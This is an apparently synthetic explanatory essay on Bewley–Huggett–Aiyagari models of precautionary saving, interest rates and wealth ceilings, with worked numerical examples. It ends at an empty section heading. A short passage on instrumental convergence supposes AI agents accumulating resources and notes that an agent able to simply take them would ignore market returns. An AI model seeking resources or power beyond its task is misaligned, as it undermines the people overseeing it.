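# Falling returns when many precautionary savers compete: Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economies and populations of AI agents

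## Savers who cannot insure themselves, and the question about AI agents

A Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economy is a macroeconomic model in which a very large number of households save to protect themselves because they cannot insure against ups and downs in their income. It is named after the economists Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and S. Rao Aiyagari. Economists use such models to analyze policy, price assets and understand inequality (Toda and Walsh, 2024, *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*). In the standard version, households start out alike but end up with very different amounts of wealth because some have better luck than others.

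The models also bear on whether total wealth would grow without limit if many households each wanted a larger reserve. It might, since a household that feels unsafe has no obvious point at which to stop saving. Or the total might stop growing because the return on saving falls as households all try to lend and invest more, until a larger reserve is no longer worth the spending they give up. People who worry about AI systems acquiring resources face a similar question.

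### Impatience, interest and dislike of risk

The rate of time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a saver discounts future well-being. A household with ρ = 4% values a unit of well-being next year at 1/1.04, or about 0.96, of a unit today. This fraction is the discount factor, β = 1/(1+ρ). The interest rate, r, is the real yearly return on saving after depreciation, and R = 1+r is the gross return. A bond that costs 0.98 today and pays 1 next year has an r of about 2%. Much of the theory depends on whether ρ or r is larger.

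Take a household with no uncertainty at all. It can spend one more unit today, which adds u′(cₜ) to its well-being, where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. Or it can save the unit and have R units next year, each worth βu′(cₜ₊₁) from today's point of view. Under the best plan the household is indifferent between the two:

u′(cₜ) = βR u′(cₜ₊₁)

This is the Euler equation. If r equals ρ, βR = 1 and consumption stays level. The household postpones consumption if r is above ρ and spends early if r is below ρ. Violante's textbook chapter *Consumption* shows that, in the most common specification, consumption changes each year by a factor of (βR)^(1/γ). With ρ = 4% and γ = 2, consumption rises by about 1% a year at an interest rate of 6% and falls by about 1% a year at 2%.

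The γ in that formula is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a saver dislikes proportional swings in consumption. It sets the curvature of the utility function, u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1. The function is increasing and concave, so each extra unit of consumption raises utility, but by less than the one before. A coin toss between consuming 10 and consuming 30 averages 20, but a household with γ = 1 values it only as much as a certain 17.3. With γ = 2 the equivalent certain amount is 15, and with γ = 3 it is 13.4. Huggett (1990), in *The Risk-Free Rate in Heterogeneous-Agent, Incomplete-Insurance Economies*, used 1.5 as his main value, based on earlier studies of individual behaviour.

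### Why risk leads to saving

A household that dislikes risk does not necessarily save more when it faces risk. Suppose such a household earns 20 this year and will earn either 10 or 30 next year, with equal probability, and suppose for simplicity that ρ and r are both zero. If next year's income were a certain 20, the household would save nothing. With the uncertain income, it might still save nothing.

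Under quadratic utility, the risk doesn't make the household save more, even though quadratic utility is concave. Marginal utility is then a straight line, so its average over 10 and 30 equals its value at 20, and the risk doesn't change the expected value of an extra unit next year. With γ = 2, marginal utility follows the curve 1/c². Its average over 10 and 30 is more than twice its value at 20, because the bad outcome raises the value of an extra unit by much more than the good outcome lowers it. The household therefore saves just under 3, compared with 2.25 when γ = 1 and about 3.4 when γ = 3.

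Economists call this property, convex marginal utility, prudence, and they call the extra saving precautionary saving. The precautionary motive helps explain why people with volatile incomes tend to save more than people with stable ones, and Jappelli and Pistaferri cite this pattern as evidence for it in *The Precautionary Saving Model*. Earlier theorists often assumed quadratic utility to remove the motive, an assumption Wang considers implausible in *Caballero Meets Bewley*.

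Prudence doesn't produce extra saving against every kind of risk, though. Janiak and Rojas King (2024), in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?*, show that a prudent consumer with γ = 1 saves no more when the price level becomes uncertain, because they spend a fixed share of their money wealth whatever happens to prices. In Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari economies the risk is to income, so the coin-toss reasoning applies.

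Limits on borrowing give households another reason to save. A household with no wealth and no access to credit that normally earns 20 but earns 10 this year would like to borrow against better years, but it has to consume 10. If it foresees such a year, it has reason to save beforehand. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)*, a set of university course notes, explains that even a limit that does not bind today lowers consumption today if it might bind later.

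The loosest workable limit is the natural borrowing limit, which is the largest debt a household could service even if its income stayed at the lowest possible level forever. If that level is 10 a year and r is 4%, interest on a debt of 250 takes the whole income, so 250 is the maximum. If income can fall to zero, the natural limit is also zero. Lenders can set stricter limits.

### Insurance, and its absence

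Insurance would make much of this saving unnecessary. Suppose a coin toss decides each year which of two farmers harvests 30 and which harvests 10. If they agree that the one with the larger harvest will give the other 10, each eats 20 every year. Economists call risk idiosyncratic when it hits individuals separately and averages out over the population. A large population can in principle eliminate such risk completely by sharing it.

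In complete markets, people can buy a contract for every possible event. In incomplete markets, they cannot insure against their own income risk and can only save or borrow within a limit. Violante calls this self-insurance, because the household shifts its own resources over time instead of sharing risk with other people. Self-insurance works well against temporary losses. With quadratic utility, no binding borrowing limit and r = ρ = 4%, a one-off loss of 100 lowers yearly consumption by only about 3.85, whereas a permanent loss of 100 a year lowers it by the full 100.

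The evidence puts real households somewhere between full insurance and none. Under full insurance, a household's consumption would follow national consumption and not depend on the household's own income. Violante reviews a series of tests from the 1990s and later that reject this. John Cochrane, using a long-running survey of American families, looked at events such as illness, involuntary job loss and strikes, and found that food spending responded to many of them, though not one for one. Orazio Attanasio and Steven Davis compared age and education groups in the United States in the 1980s and called their result a "spectacular failure" of full insurance.

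Economists explain the missing contracts by noting that an insurer cannot easily observe effort or income, and that a lucky farmer may refuse to hand over the 10. Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari models mostly leave these explanations out and simply assume that households can trade only one safe asset. This makes the models easy to compare with data, but it also means that households never develop better contracts, however risky life becomes. That is a weakness when the question is how far the need for reserves can grow.

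### The full-insurance benchmark

Suppose now that all households have the same ρ, that they can insure fully against idiosyncratic risk, and that the economy as a whole faces no risk. In the long run each household consumes the same amount every year. Put a constant c into the Euler equation and u′(c) cancels from both sides, leaving βR = 1. So the long-run interest rate equals the rate of time preference:

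r = ρ

Another textbook chapter, Krusell and Ríos-Rull's *Inequality*, writes the condition as β(1 + r − δ) = 1, where δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. It subtracts δ because its r is the return before depreciation.

If ρ is 4% and capital is scarce enough for r to be 6%, every household wants to save. Their savings pay for machines and buildings, and each addition earns a little less than the one before, so r falls. If r were 2%, households would run down their wealth, capital would shrink and r would rise. When r is 4%, households want neither to add to their wealth nor to run it down, so r stays there.

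With the production function y = k^α, where y is output, k is capital and α is the share of output that goes to capital, competitive firms pay a return of r = αk^(α−1) − δ. Setting r equal to ρ gives a capital stock worth α/(ρ+δ) years of output. For α = 0.36 and δ = 8%, that is three years of output if ρ = 4% and four if ρ = 1%. Total wealth in the benchmark is therefore finite, even though every household would gladly accept more. Households have stopped adding to their wealth because the return no longer compensates them for waiting.

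The benchmark determines total wealth but not how it is divided among households. Krusell and Ríos-Rull show that any starting distribution of wealth can last forever, provided it adds up to the right total. At an interest rate of 4%, a household with 100 more than its neighbour consumes 4 more each year and keeps the 100. Without insurance, luck shapes the long-run distribution, and r settles below ρ. The wider that gap, the more strongly the precautionary motive affects the market.

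### Stationary equilibrium

Individual households' wealth keeps changing in these economies, so economists look for a stationary equilibrium, in which the distribution of wealth, total wealth and prices stay constant even as households move up and down the distribution.

In Huggett's model, a period lasts two months. A person with work has a 92.5% chance of having work in the next period, and a person without work has a 50% chance of still being without it. If 130 out of 1,000 people are out of work, about 65 of them find jobs over the next two months, and about 65 of the other 870 lose theirs. There are still 130 people out of work, but half of them had jobs two months earlier. In a stationary equilibrium, the same balance must hold for wealth, so as many people enter any range of wealth as leave it.

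Each household must also do the best it can at the going interest rate. Households are price-takers, meaning that each takes the rate as given because it is too small to move it. The market must clear. If households only lend to one another, one person's savings are another person's debt, so savings net of debts must add up to zero. If firms use capital, household savings must equal the capital that firms want to rent. Huggett studied only stationary equilibria because general methods for characterising an economy with a changing distribution did not yet exist.

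### Who built the models

These models build on Bewley's work. His *The permanent income hypothesis* (1977) formalized Milton Friedman's idea that households base their spending on long-run income rather than on what they earn this year. In papers up to 1986, he studied economies in which such households hold money as a reserve. Friedman had recommended a return on money equal to the rate of time preference, ρ. This is a problem in Bewley's setting because the demand for money grows without bound as its return approaches ρ, as *The Effects of Interest Rate on the Optimal Consumption Path* recounts.

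Krusell and Ríos-Rull regard Ayşe İmrohoroğlu's 1989 article on the welfare costs of business cycles as the first paper of the literature in its present form. Its model had many households with uninsured risk and an interest rate fixed from outside the model. Huggett let the rate adjust. He wanted to know why safe debt in the United States had paid an average real return below 1%, when models with a single representative household implied much more. The rate was about 4% in the comparable economy with one representative household, and lower in every version he computed with uninsured risk. His economy had loans between households but no capital, and he named adding capital as an interesting extension.

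Aiyagari (1994), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, made that extension by putting the same kind of saver into the standard growth model, where savings pay for productive capital. For plausible parameter values, he found that precaution adds only modestly to a country's total saving. Saïdi, Cherrier and Duarte, in *Household heterogeneity in macroeconomic models*, trace models of this kind to separate communities of economists in the United States and Europe, whose work became one recognisable literature only by the early 2000s.

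### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed an argument about advanced AI that starts from a similar observation about individual motives. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would all find resources and power useful. An agent built to prove theorems and one built to run a shipping company would both do better with more computing power and money, though neither values these things for themselves. Falling returns bear on the thesis because how much more an agent has reason to want depends on what the next unit of resources will bring in, and that may depend on how many other agents are seeking the same resources.

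Precautionary savers hold wealth only to protect their consumption. If AI agents also acquired resources by saving and investing at market prices, their combined demand could lower the return for all of them, and an agent that weighed the return against its impatience might at some point stop adding to its holdings. This reasoning applies only if the agent discounts the future at all and wants wealth for what it can buy. It also requires a market in which agents pay for what they get, since an agent that can simply take resources need not care what return they earn at market prices.

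## Why one saver's wealth stays finite only when interest is below impatience

Take one price-taking household that faces the same r every year. Let aₜ be its wealth at the start of year t, including that year's income, and let cₜ be its consumption. It earns interest on whatever it does not spend and receives new income yₜ₊₁ the next year:

aₜ₊₁ = R(aₜ − cₜ) + yₜ₊₁, with 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ aₜ

*A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (Ma and Toda, 2020) uses this budget constraint. It also covers a household that can borrow, if we measure the household's wealth from its debt limit instead of from zero. For example, at r = 4%, a household that earns 10 or 30 and can borrow up to the natural limit of 250 is in the same position as one that earns 0 or 20 and cannot borrow.

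### The Euler inequality

The Euler equation for a household without uncertainty has to change in two ways. Next year's marginal utility is now uncertain, so its expected value, E, takes its place. And the household may want to borrow more than it can, so the equation becomes an inequality:

u′(cₜ) ≥ βR·E[u′(cₜ₊₁)]

The value of spending one more unit today is at least as large as the value of saving it, because otherwise the household would gain by saving a little more, which it can always do. The value of spending can be larger if the household has already spent everything and cannot spend more. If the household carries any wealth into the next year, the two values are equal.

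For example, a farmer harvests 10 or 30 with equal probability, with γ = 2 and βR = 1. With no savings after a bad harvest, the farmer eats all 10, and marginal utility is 1/10², or 0.01. If the farmer would eat 10 after another bad harvest and 20 after a good one, expected marginal utility next year is only 0.00625, so the farmer would like to borrow but cannot.

### Why wealth diverges when r reaches ρ

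Let Mₜ be marginal utility in year t multiplied by (βR)ᵗ. The Euler inequality implies that the expected value of M next year is never above its value this year. Such a sequence is called a supermartingale. A gambler's fortune in a casino is an example, since it may rise on any night but does not rise on average.

M also cannot be negative, because more consumption always has some value. Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. For instance, it cannot swing between 1 and 2 forever. If it did, a gambler could profit by betting whenever it fell to 1 and stopping whenever it reached 2, but no such strategy makes money on average in an unfavourable game.

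If r is above ρ, the factor (βR)ᵗ grows without bound. With r = 6% and ρ = 4%, it is about 6.7 after 100 years and about 13,700 after 500. M can then have a finite limit only if marginal utility falls to zero, so consumption must grow without limit, with or without risk.

If r equals ρ, then βR = 1 and M is marginal utility, so marginal utility converges. If it converged to a positive number, consumption would settle at a finite level, which continuing risk rules out. Marginal utility therefore converges to zero, and consumption grows without bound.

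To see why, suppose the farmer's consumption has settled at 40 a year, r is 4%, and the farmer has 500 left after this year's spending. Interest pays for 20 of the 40 and the average harvest for the other 20. At 4%, all future consumption has a present value of 1,000. To fund it, the farmer has the 500 in savings plus future harvests, whose present value averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 35. Savings and harvests match planned consumption only if the harvests turn out to be worth exactly 500.

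If they are worth 510, the surplus compounds at 4% a year and wealth grows without bound, so the farmer has no reason to keep eating only 40. If they are worth 490, the savings eventually run out and the farmer can't keep eating 40. Consumption therefore cannot settle at 40 or at any other finite level. Marginal utility must go to zero and consumption must grow without limit. Wealth must also grow without limit, because consumption cannot exceed wealth.

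Angeletos (2004), in the lecture notes *Self Insurance and Risk Taking*, gives a shorter argument that wealth has no ceiling at r = ρ. Suppose a household had reached such a ceiling. Next year its wealth would stay there if it received the best possible income and fall below it otherwise. An extra unit of wealth would be worth the same as today in the best case and more in every other case, so its expected value would be higher next year than now. The household would therefore want to save more, which would push its wealth above the ceiling.

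Without uncertainty, wealth stays finite at the same interest rate. If the farmer knows that harvests will alternate between 10 and 30, starts with a bad one and cannot borrow, the best plan is to eat 10 in the first year and about 20.2 every year after that. Wealth never rises above 30. If a coin toss decides each harvest instead, the average is still 20, but wealth eventually grows past any limit.

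### Chamberlain and Wilson's theorem

*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) gives the general proof. The household lives forever, discounts the future, and has a utility function that is increasing, strictly concave and bounded. Income need not follow a stable pattern over time, and the interest rate may vary. When r is constant and equal to ρ, the proof requires one condition on risk. At every date, and after any history, the present value of future income must have at least some fixed positive probability of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. If income has an upper bound, it is enough that the variance of this present value never falls below some fixed positive number. Without such a condition, consumption can stay finite with positive probability.

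Requiring bounded utility rules out the standard function with constant γ, which is unbounded for every γ. Earlier work by Marilda Sotomayor allowed unbounded utility, but only for income that is independent from year to year, like the coin-toss harvests.

The question goes back to attempts in the 1970s to formalize Friedman's idea of permanent income. Menahem Yaari and Jack Schechtman studied households that neither discount the future nor earn interest. Schechtman found that if such a household cannot borrow, its wealth grows without limit while its consumption settles at average income. Bewley extended this to more general income processes and to households that discount the future only slightly. With a positive interest rate, consumption cannot settle in the same way, because interest income grows with wealth.

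Chamberlain and Wilson wrote that their proof of the result "does not provide a very convincing economic explanation". They pointed out that risk aversion alone does not explain it, because over a finite horizon a household with quadratic utility may consume its income every year, however risky that income is. Every explanation they could find for the infinite-horizon result relied on the convergence theorem.

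### Why wealth comes back down when r is below ρ

When r is below ρ, (βR)ᵗ shrinks to zero, so M can converge to zero whatever consumption does. The theorem therefore no longer implies that consumption must grow.

With constant γ, and as long as the household is not at its borrowing limit, the Euler equation is 1 = βR·E[(1+g)^(−γ)], where g is the growth rate of consumption. For small g, (1+g)^(−γ) is close to 1 − γg + ½γ(γ+1)g². Substituting this and rearranging gives

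E[g] ≈ (r − ρ)/γ + ½(γ+1)v

where v is the variance of consumption growth. The first term is negative when r is below ρ and reflects impatience. The second is always positive and reflects precaution. Its coefficient depends on γ + 1, which economists call relative prudence.

With r = 3%, ρ = 4% and γ = 2, impatience lowers consumption by 0.5% a year. Precaution offsets this when 1.5v = 0.005, so that the standard deviation of consumption growth is about 5.8%. If the standard deviation is 10%, consumption grows by 1% a year on average, because the household holds spending down now to build a reserve. If it is 2%, consumption falls by about 0.44% a year on average as the household runs its reserve down.

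The size of v depends mainly on wealth. A household without savings has to cut its spending when its income falls, but a rich one can keep its spending almost unchanged. Ma and Toda show that consumption becomes almost proportional to wealth for the very rich, and that the proportion does not depend on income risk. When the return is safe and βR^(1−γ) is below 1, this proportion is 1 − (βR^(1−γ))^(1/γ), or about 3.4% in this example. So when the farmer is rich, a harvest 10 above average raises yearly consumption by only about 0.34. If the farmer normally eats 40, that is a change of less than 1%, far below the 5.8% at which precaution and impatience balance.

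Carroll (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, studies households whose income occasionally drops to zero. Their expected consumption growth rises without limit as their resources approach zero, and approaches the value it would have without risk as they become very rich. Households therefore build up wealth as a precaution when they have little, and spend it down out of impatience when they have a lot.

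Carroll also lets income grow over time, so r can exceed ρ without wealth outgrowing income. Without risk, his condition for wealth to stay in proportion to income is that (βR)^(1/γ) is below the growth factor of income. If income grows by 2% a year, ρ = 4% and γ = 2, this holds for any r below about 8.2%. Wealth then grows forever, but no faster than income.

The drift formula also shows how slowly wealth can diverge when r equals ρ. With both at 4%, a harvest 10 above average raises the farmer's consumption by about 0.38. If consumption is 40, its expected growth is only about 0.014% a year. Consumption would take about 5,000 years to double at that rate, and growth slows further as wealth rises.

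All these growth rates are approximations. For a coin-toss risk, the standard deviation at which expected growth is zero is 5.8% by the approximation and 5.7% by exact calculation. The approximation is much less accurate for large swings. If γ = 2 and consumption may rise or fall by half, expected marginal utility is 2.2 times today's value, but the approximation gives 1.75. Angeletos uses γ/2 instead of ½(γ+1) because he starts from a different utility function, which would raise the zero-growth standard deviation from 5.8% to 7.1%.

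Economists have also used such approximations to estimate prudence from data, and *Approximation Bias in Linearized Euler Equations* describes the results as puzzling. Carroll (1997), in *Death to the Log-Linearized Consumption Euler Equation!*, tested the method on simulated consumers and found that including the variance term did not help much. The formula is useful for seeing which force is stronger but poorly suited to measurement.

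### What the ceiling on wealth requires

Wealth has a ceiling only if a fixed amount of income risk stops mattering to people who are rich enough. In *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026) assume that absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, goes to zero as consumption rises. This holds whenever relative risk aversion stays bounded, which is Aiyagari's condition and is true of every utility function with constant relative risk aversion γ.

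Under this assumption, a very rich household's marginal utility next year is almost the same whether its income turns out high or low. When r is below ρ, the Euler equation then requires marginal utility to be higher next year even after the best possible income, so the household's consumption and wealth fall whatever its income. Ma and colleagues prove that a household that starts below a certain finite level of wealth never exceeds it, and that one that starts above that level falls to it in finite time.

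For the farmer with r = 3%, ρ = 4% and γ = 2, this ceiling is about 1,400 by a rough calculation, or 70 years of average harvests. The farmer would approach it only after an extremely long run of good harvests.

Exponential utility, u(c) = −e^(−Γc)/Γ, violates the assumption because its absolute risk aversion is Γ at every level of consumption. In Angeletos's version, the expected yearly change in consumption is ln(βR)/Γ + (Γ/2)·Var(c), and the variance is the same for rich and poor households. If precaution outweighs impatience at one level of wealth, it does so at every level, and expected consumption keeps rising however rich the household becomes. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, notes that without a condition of this kind, wealth can go to infinity with certainty even when r is below ρ.

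The ceiling on wealth also depends on income having an upper bound. If income is unbounded, wealth is too, but *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018) shows that very large fortunes are about as rare as very large incomes when relative risk aversion is bounded. The return must also be safe, because a long enough run of good returns can carry a household to any level of wealth, as *The Income Fluctuation Problem and the Evolution of Wealth* (2019) explains.

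### The asset supply curve

The asset supply curve gives the total wealth that savers hold in the long run at each interest rate. We can derive it from one household's behaviour. Ma and colleagues show that, if any income level can follow any other, the distribution of wealth converges to the same stationary distribution from any starting point. One household's average wealth over a very long time then equals the average across a large population.

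Households may hold no wealth when the interest rate is low enough, and Höfer derives the exact threshold. Suppose income is either 30 or 10, γ = 2, ρ = 4%, borrowing is impossible, and a household with the high income has a 0.5% chance per year of dropping to the low one. The drop would multiply marginal utility by nine, so the risk raises expected marginal utility by 8 × 0.5% = 4% a year. When r is zero, this exactly offsets impatience, so at zero or any negative interest rate every household spends all its income.

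The curve cannot extend to r = ρ, where βR = 1. In a stationary population, average marginal utility is the same every year. Averaging the Euler inequality over all households shows that this average is at least βR times itself, and more than that if some households are at their borrowing limit. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* uses this argument to show that βR must be below 1.

As r approaches ρ from below, total wealth goes to infinity. Ma and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If average wealth stayed bounded, there would be a stationary distribution with finite average wealth at r = ρ. The Euler inequality would then imply that each household's consumption is constant, which is impossible while income is risky. The farmer's ceiling rises from about 1,400 at an interest rate of 3% to about 20,000 at 3.9%. Average wealth rises more slowly. In Angeletos's rough version it is proportional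 to 1/√(ρ−r), so it roughly triples each time the gap between ρ and r shrinks to a tenth of its size.

Between these extremes the curve is continuous but does not always slope upward. Höfer proves that, with constant γ and no borrowing, total wealth never falls as r rises if γ is at most 1, but that for every γ above 1 there is some economy in which households hold less wealth when r is higher.

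## How lending among savers pushes the interest rate down

The asset supply curve gives the wealth that households want to hold at each interest rate. To find the resulting rate, we also need to know how much wealth is available. In the economy that Huggett studied, total wealth, net of debts, is zero. Each household receives some of a perishable good every period. Nobody can use the good to produce anything, so households can save only by lending to each other.

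Households lend by buying bonds, each a promise to deliver one unit of the good next period. A bond that costs q today pays an interest rate of 1/q − 1 per period. Since each bond is also someone's debt, households' total wealth is always zero.

Suppose 1,000 households each decide to save one more unit. There are now 1,000 buyers of bonds and no sellers, so the plans cannot all succeed. The price of bonds rises, which lowers the interest rate r, until some households drop their plans to save more and others are willing to borrow. A stronger precautionary motive therefore lowers r and leaves total wealth unchanged.

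### Finding the rate that clears the market

Huggett's economy has no simple formula for the equilibrium rate, so he searched for it by computer:

1. Pick a trial bond price, and work out how much a household would save at that price for each level of wealth and income.
2. Let a large population follow this saving rule until the distribution of wealth stops changing.
3. Add up everyone's bonds and subtract everyone's debts.
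4. If the result is positive, households want to hold more bonds than borrowers want to sell. Raise the price, which lowers r, and start again. If the result is negative, lower the price.

Maffezzoli (2012), in *Bewely models*, states the last step in terms of r and lowers r when there is excess demand for bonds. A lower rate makes lending less rewarding and borrowing cheaper, and in Huggett's examples this always reduced the excess demand. Huggett did not prove that such an economy has only one equilibrium.

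Huggett stopped searching for the interest rate r when average bond holdings were within 0.005 of zero, in units where an employed person earns 1 per period. In one of his economies, any r between 1.16% and 1.18% met this standard.

### Huggett's numbers

A person in Huggett's model earns 1 in a two-month period with work and 0.1 in a period without it. Given the chances of finding and losing work described earlier, average income is about 0.88 per period, or 5.3 per year. A spell without work lasts 17 weeks on average. Unemployment spells among American men averaged 12.3 weeks between 1948 and 1988, but Huggett chose a longer duration because many of those spells ended with the person leaving the labour force instead of finding a job. The standard deviation of yearly earnings in the model is 20% of the mean.

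The yearly discount factor is 0.96, so ρ is about 4.2%. Huggett varied how much a household may borrow. Edmond's *Introduction to incomplete markets* reprints the main results from Huggett's published 1993 version, and the table shows them beside those from the 1990 working paper.

| Borrowing limit | Limit in months of average income | r with γ = 1.5 (1993) | r with γ = 1.5 (1990) | r with γ = 3 (1990) |
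|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | −7.1% | −7.4% | −23% |
| 4 | 9 | 2.3% | 1.2% | −4.5% |
| 6 | 14 | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 18 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

At the tightest limit, a household pays 1.0124 for a bond that repays 1 two months later. It accepts the loss because any food it doesn't eat or lend will rot. The same price benefits a household at the debt limit, which owes 2, sells new bonds for 2.025, and has 0.025 left over to eat. If households could store food without loss, nobody would lend at a negative rate, so r could not fall below zero.

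The two versions use nearly the same parameters, so their results probably differ because of numerical approximation. The computer calculates savings only at selected levels of wealth and fills in the values between them. When Huggett doubled the spacing between those levels in the 1990 economy with a limit of 4, average bond holdings at the same price went from almost zero to 0.065, 13 times his tolerance. Kirkby (2021), in *Quantitative Macro*, recomputed the published tables with a very fine grid. Half of Huggett's numbers were within 1.5% of the new ones and a quarter were off by 13.4% or more, but the main conclusions held up.

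This explains part of the low return on safe debt. Edmond gives a borrowing limit of one year's income as Huggett's preferred case. With γ = 1.5, the published results for that case put r between 2.3% and 3.4%, which is lower than 4.2% but still well above the historical average of less than 1%. r falls below 1% only if the limit is less than about nine months of income or γ is higher. Huggett acknowledged that not every feasible limit made r dramatically lower than in the representative-household economy, and he wanted a theory of what determines the limits.

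Huggett's economy also has no growth, which makes the puzzle look smaller than it is. If everyone's consumption grows at a steady rate g without risk, r is roughly ρ + γg, because households that expect to be richer want to borrow against their future income. With growth of 1.8% a year and γ = 1.5, r is nearly 7%. Edmond points out that γ = 20 would imply a rate of about 40%. In Huggett's economy, higher risk aversion (γ) lowers r, because it strengthens the precautionary motive and there is no growth to borrow against. In an economy with both growth and uninsured risk, a higher γ would raise r through the desire to borrow and lower it through precautionary saving.

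### Why a tighter limit lowers the rate

A household's reserve against bad luck is its savings plus what it can still borrow. If the borrowing limit is 2, a household that owes 1 can borrow 1 more, so its reserve is 1. A household with savings of 3 can borrow 2, so its reserve is 5. Since average wealth is zero, the average reserve equals the borrowing limit, and it can grow only if lenders let households go deeper into debt.

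Losing work costs 0.9 per period, so an average spell of two periods costs 1.8. With a limit of 2, the average household can just get through an average spell. But one spell in eight lasts at least four periods and costs at least 3.6, so households would like much more protection. At an interest rate near 4% they would all try to save, and r has to fall to −7.1% before they settle for an average reserve of 2. With a limit of 8, the average reserve covers almost nine periods without work, so households want little more and r is only slightly below ρ.

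When the borrowing limit tightens, households that are already deep in debt have to borrow less, so there are fewer bonds to buy. Households with some savings want more bonds, because they can no longer count on credit if their income falls.

Guerrieri and Lorenzoni (2017), in *Credit Crises, Precautionary Savings, and the Liquidity Trap*, studied the same two responses in a related economy after an unexpected and permanent cut in how much households can borrow. The interest rate fell most in the short run because, as they explain in their 2011 draft, many households are suddenly far below the reserve they want and try to rebuild it at the same time. Once they have rebuilt it, the rate rises again but stays below its old level. The size and length of the fall are less certain, because Kirkby found that other reasonable ways of approximating income risk in this model can hold the rate at zero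 for decades, compared with a few years in the original.

The extreme case is a ban on borrowing. *Asset prices in a Huggett economy* (Krusell, Mukoyama and Smith, 2011) uses such "maximally tight" limits because they make the model solvable by hand. If nobody can borrow, nobody can lend, so every household consumes exactly its income. The bond price must be high enough that even the household most eager to save doesn't want to buy a bond.

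In Huggett's calibration with γ = 1.5, that household is one with work. It has a 7.5% chance of losing its job, which would raise its marginal utility by a factor of 0.1^(−1.5), or about 32. It would pay up to

β(0.925 + 0.075 × 31.6) ≈ 3.27

for a bond that repays 1 two months later, where β is the two-month discount factor of about 0.993. The bond must therefore cost at least 3.27, which implies a yearly return of about −99.9%. Total wealth is still zero, as it is at every other limit.

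### A case with an exact formula

In Wang's version of this economy, one equation determines the equilibrium interest rate. Households have exponential utility, with constant absolute risk aversion θ (written Γ above). They can borrow freely, provided their debt doesn't grow too fast. Each year's income is a fraction φ of last year's, plus a constant and a random shock with standard deviation σ. When φ is high, the effects of a shock last a long time.

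Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution. A shock of σ changes this year's income by σ, next year's by φσ, the year after that by φ²σ, and so on. In Wang's timing, the present value of all these changes is σ/(1+r−φ). The household consumes the interest on it, so the standard deviation of the yearly change in consumption is

s = rσ/(1+r−φ)

Let m be the average yearly change in consumption. Multiplying Angeletos's formula for it by θ gives

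θm = ½θ²s² − ln((1+ρ)/(1+r))

The first term on the right is precaution and the second is impatience. Since m is the same for rich and poor, and total consumption must equal total income, which is constant, m has to be zero. The equilibrium rate therefore satisfies

ln(1+r) = ln(1+ρ) − ½θ²s²

Take ρ = 4%, θ = 3, φ = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and an average income of 1. Away from equilibrium, m is not zero, and a household that wants its consumption to rise by m every year has to add m/r to its wealth each year. This lets us follow the search for the right rate:

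| Trial r | Impatience | Precaution | Average amount households want to add to wealth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0.0356 | 0.30 |
| 3% | 0.0097 | 0.0253 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.0194 | 0.0147 | −0.08 |
| 2.23% | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0 |

At an interest rate of 4%, households on average want to save 30% of their income, so the supply of loans exceeds demand. At 2%, they want to borrow on average. The market clears at about 2.23%, where s is about 0.062. A lower r reduces saving by increasing impatience and by weakening precaution, since consumption then responds less to each shock. With normal shocks and φ between 0 and 1, there is therefore only one equilibrium.

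Doubling either θ or σ lowers the equilibrium rate to about 1.2%. The persistence of income matters even more. If income varied just as much overall but each year's income were independent of the last, the rate would be about 3.75%, because households can easily smooth out a bad year when the next one is likely to be better.

In this model, r stays above zero however strong the precautionary motive is. As r approaches zero, a household that lives forever and can borrow freely spreads each shock over so many years that its consumption barely changes. Its precautionary motive then disappears, leaving only its impatience. The negative rates in Huggett's economy therefore depend on its borrowing limits.

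### Zero total wealth and growing fortunes

In Wang's equilibrium, precaution and impatience cancel exactly for every household, whether rich or poor. Nothing pulls a household's wealth back towards an average level. Each year it changes by

(1−φ)/(1+r−φ) × (income − average income)

or about 0.69 times the gap in the example. Lucky households get richer and unlucky ones sink further into debt, and none of them has a reason to reverse course.

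Suppose everyone starts with zero wealth and incomes already have their long-run distribution. After 100 years, the standard deviation of wealth is about 25 years of average income. After 400 years it is about 54, and it keeps growing roughly with the square root of time. Half the households are in debt, and after a century the average debtor owes about 20 years of average income. Total wealth stays at zero and r stays constant throughout, but these two conditions alone do not limit how much any one household can own or owe.

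This is not a full stationary equilibrium as defined earlier, because the distribution of wealth keeps spreading out. Wang suggests stopping this by letting each household die with some fixed probability every year, which limits how long fortunes and debts can build up. The risk of death also makes households less patient, which changes the equilibrium rate.

The example becomes unrealistic well before fortunes grow very large. After 100 years, about 6% of households have negative consumption, which exponential utility allows but which is impossible for real households. Constant relative risk aversion rules this out because marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero.

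In Huggett's economy, γ is constant and r is below ρ, so wealth has the kind of ceiling described earlier. Kam and Lee's *On Stationary Recursive Equilibria and Non-Degenerate State Spaces* completed his proof of this. It also showed that households cannot all be stuck at the borrowing limit, because everyone would then be in debt and there would be no lenders. In equilibrium, a household at the limit starts to pay off its debt when it receives the high income, and a household at the top of the wealth range runs down its savings when its income drops.

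Wang's formula can still be a good approximation when risk is small. He compared its consumption rule with the best rule for households with γ = 3 and ρ = 5%. The two were close when income was either 0.9 or 1.1, but when it was either 0.8 or 1.2, the poor consumed too much under Wang's rule and the rich too little. The difference may be minor over a few years, but it determines whether households' wealth eventually stops growing.

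## How much capital accumulates when savings fund production

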